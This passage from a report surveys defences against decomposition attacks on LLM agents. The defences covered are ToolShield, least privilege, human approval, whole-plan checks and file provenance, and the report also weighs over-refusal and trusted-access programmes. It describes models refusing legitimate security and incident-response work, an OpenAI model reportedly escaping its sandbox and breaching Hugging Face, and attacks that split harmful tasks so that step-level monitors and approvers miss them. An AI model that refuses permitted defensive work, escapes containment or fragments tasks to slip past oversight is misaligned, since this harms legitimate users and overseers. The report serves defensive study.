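3. It turns each attempt into a general safety lesson. A refusal shows which warning signs it recognised, and a completed task shows which ones it missed.
4. It adds the lesson to a list or uses it to improve an existing one, unless the list already covers the point.

The finished list is about 2,500 to 6,400 tokens long, and the agent reads it in every later session. The list works without retraining the model, as does the instruction that made image generators describe a picture before drawing it.

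ToolShield lowered the attack success rate on the multi-message tasks in MT-AgentRisk by 19 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved most, from 72% to 22%. On the 100 tasks that human specialists had split, its rate fell from 93% to 18%. ToolShield's lessons helped about equally against both kinds of task in the benchmark, with agents refusing 45% to 46% of the decompositions on average and 46% to 49% of the disguised instructions.

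Li and colleagues also compared defences on a sample of 100 tasks. Without a defence, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 88% of the time. The rate was 15% with ToolShield, 16% with a second model that checked every step, and 7% with both. ToolShield cost about half as much to run as the second model. ToolShield protected Gemini 3 Flash much less, lowering the attack success rate from 81% to 57%.

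With ToolShield, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of 170 harmless tasks and completed 94.1% of them, compared with 95.3% without it. The true rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as 1.7%. These were general tasks, which may not closely resemble the harmful ones. Ten further tasks were more similar because a model wrote them to trigger particular lessons, and the agent completed all ten.

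Other researchers have reproduced the main result. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), ToolShield lowered the average success rate on MT-AgentRisk from 84% to 55%. The paper's own defence, DART, lowered it to 25% by adding a reminder only when a session started to drift towards harm. DART reduced ordinary usefulness more, scoring 85% compared with ToolShield's 91%.

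ToolShield has an advantage in such comparisons. *STAC* (2025) points out that ToolShield learns from attacks in the same environments that the test uses, while the other defences in that study did not. In MT-AgentRisk, the agent can also read the earlier messages. In DecompBench, the agent would have ToolShield's lessons but not the earlier messages to apply them to.

Guards that check an agent from outside have had mixed results. The second model in Li and colleagues' comparison did about as well as ToolShield, but two guards in *TACT-Bench* (2026) had much smaller effects when tested on six current assistants against attackers who adapt during a conversation. The average failure rate fell from about 39% to 31% with one guard and 30% with the other, Policy-Guard. Policy-Guard barely improved an overall score that also accounts for lost capability, and it made that score slightly worse for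 Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Limiting what the tools may do

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, traces harmful actions by agents to three root causes. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, summarises them as excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The usual remedy for the first two is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its job requires.

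In the meeting room example, the office could let each employee reserve the large room for at most two days a week. The agent couldn't make the third booking, whatever reason the employee gave, and nobody would have to work out what the employee intended. But a colleague who needed the room for a real week-long training course would have to ask for an exception.

The limit works because it counts bookings over time. By contrast, AgentSpec, a system of hand-written rules, checks each tool call separately. According to *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, its rules don't fire on decomposition attacks because each call satisfies them. Least privilege also does little against someone whose job requires every permission the attack uses, such as an accountant who has to be able to change financial records.

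The remedy for excessive autonomy is human approval. Requiring approval for every action would make an agent nearly useless, so it makes sense to require it only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a backup or sending a payment. But an approver who sees one step at a time can miss an attack split across several steps, just as a filter can. A manager asked to approve reserving the room on Friday will probably agree, unless the request also shows the other four bookings. Approvers may also stop reading carefully if they get dozens of requests a day.

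Ahad and colleagues recommend checking an agent's whole plan before any step runs, because a plan can break a rule that no single step breaks. Their check caught all ten harmful plans in a small test, but that score was guaranteed, because a case counted as a harmful plan only if one part of the check had already judged it unsafe. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only eight ordinary harmless plans, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 30%. The check suits a system that divides a large request into steps itself, but if a user divides the task by hand, the system never receives the whole plan to check.

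*Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends labelling each file with its origin, because agent systems rarely record who wrote a file and why. The paper outlines this remedy but doesn't measure how well it works. It suits DecompBench, where the subtasks were linked only by the files and records they left behind. If several accounts contribute to the same file, the labels could connect those accounts even when the provider can't tell that one person owns them all. A monitor would still have to judge whether the connected steps are harmful.

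### When the user is the adversary

Many defences for agents are designed for honest users and outside threats such as prompt injection. Information-flow control, a common method, marks data from untrusted sources and stops it from influencing sensitive actions. In a decomposition attack, the instructions come from the user, so they are not marked as untrusted. Similarly, Ahad and colleagues point out that two such systems, FIDES and CaMeL, check each step of an attack just before it runs and find nothing wrong with it.

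Part of the method still helps. A rule that customer records may not leave the company restricts the result, so it applies whether the request comes from a malicious web page or a malicious employee.

Who runs the system matters more. An employee who misuses a company's agent faces limits that someone else has set, but a person who runs an agent on their own computer can change its permissions and approve its actions. Some of the criminals in Talos's study of exposed logs did something similar by writing blanket authorisations into files that their coding assistants read.

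| Limit | If someone else runs the system | If the user runs the system |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | Works for anything the user isn't allowed to do | Works only on other people's systems |
| Human approval | Works if a second person approves | Fails, because users approve their own actions |
| Check on the whole plan | Works if the system writes the plan | Works only if the model's provider runs the check |
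| Records of where files came from | Works if the user can't edit them | Fails, because the user can delete or forge them |

If the attacker controls the whole environment, the remaining obstacles are the model's own training, the provider's checks and the target's defences. For example, a bank can require two people to approve a large transfer, no matter whose agent requests it.

### What stricter filters cost

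Decomposition attacks use harmless subtasks that also occur in ordinary work. A filter strict enough to block the subtasks in DecompBench would also block employees who query a database or edit a file for good reasons. Even a small error rate adds up when an agent makes many tool calls. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls, it will interrupt about 26% of jobs that take 30 calls each, assuming the errors are independent.

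*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured over-refusal, the share of safe prompts that a model wrongly refuses in full or in part. The defences refused more often on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, than on ordinary conversations. Defences that used a rule-based check, such as a limit on how unusual a text may be, were the most prone to over-refusal. The effects of some other defences varied widely between models, so a company can't assume that a rate measured on one model will apply to another.

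Security work is a hard case because defenders study the same tools and commands that attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security terms.

One alternative is to judge a request by its likely effects. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes five criteria, including how much the request would help an attacker, how much it would help a defender and how often legitimate users make it. The last criterion resembles the number of honest requests in Sun and colleagues' formula, and both have the weakness that someone has to estimate them. The criteria would usually favour answering the parts of a split task.

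The best-known case of refusals hindering defenders is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, so the providers' filters blocked the requests. The company said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

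Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* cites this case as a warning to other security teams and says the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It adds, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The headline of Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* is harsher, saying the guardrails of US models "stymied its defense".

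Talos argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. This is true of some attackers, but the logs Talos collected also include a user who had to argue with a model over each fix to a tool. Talos gives no refusal rate and advises security teams to measure their own. It also suggests keeping an unrestricted model in reserve, for example by using software that automatically sends it the requests another model refuses. Such software would also reroute a dishonest employee's requests, so the company would need its own safeguards.

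These refusals came from filters reacting to openly suspicious material. A filter strict enough to stop decomposition attacks would have to block requests that are much more ordinary, which would affect many legitimate users outside security teams.

### Trusted access for verified professionals

Anthropic and OpenAI try to reduce this burden by relaxing their safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how many of 50 test tasks Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked for different users.

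| Access | Who can apply | Typical work | Users allowed | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | – | – | – | 50 of 50 |
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware | No default limit | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Up to 75 | 0 of 50 |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | No figure |

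With Red Team access, the model completed 34 of the tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. These figures show how strongly access now depends on verification, and that the lowest tier may not help someone whose work includes tasks like these. They don't measure over-refusal, because whether a block is a mistake depends on who is asking.

Individual applicants must pass Anthropic's identity check, and organisations must supply registration details and meet security requirements. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. They may use the programme only for their own organisation's security unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. Every tier still prohibits some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

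OpenAI's programme has similar conditions. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approval is not automatic and the benefits vary with the access granted. OpenAI's contract for businesses permits use only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes" and forbids customers to share their credentials. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion, without a refund. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must cover any resulting claims against OpenAI, without the usual limit on liability.

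The most powerful models have extra restrictions. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of vetted customers. OpenAI also added identity and account-security requirements, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when someone asks for high-risk work.

*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how Anthropic's filters blocked Helton's work and how the company approved him for dual-use security work a few days after he applied. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews.

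Approved users still get refusals, however. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes complaints that the same request from a verified user may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. The report also says that Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, believes such policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still be blocked from doing permitted work.

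Privacy is another objection. In autumn 2026, OpenAI told some members that it would use their session data to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Johnson reports that users were angry because they feared OpenAI would train competing products on their work. OpenAI then said that members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

The programmes also exclude some legitimate users. Anthropic doesn't offer its programme on the free plan, and independent researchers can't get more than Defense access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and considers whether a government could compel access.

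*The waitlist is not the control* (Kale, 2026) argues that a vendor's decision to admit a company after verification doesn't show that the company is ready to use such a model safely. This matters most in the Red Team tier, where the filters blocked nothing in the test. A dishonest employee with that access would have little reason to split a task, so the company would have to rely more on its own permissions and approvals to prevent misuse.

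Trusted access also covers only a few professions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but the tasks in DecompBench include financial crime, tampering with audit records and deceiving staff. Accountants, auditors and office managers do the harmless parts of those tasks every day. If companies tightened their filters to catch such attacks, these users would have no comparable programme.
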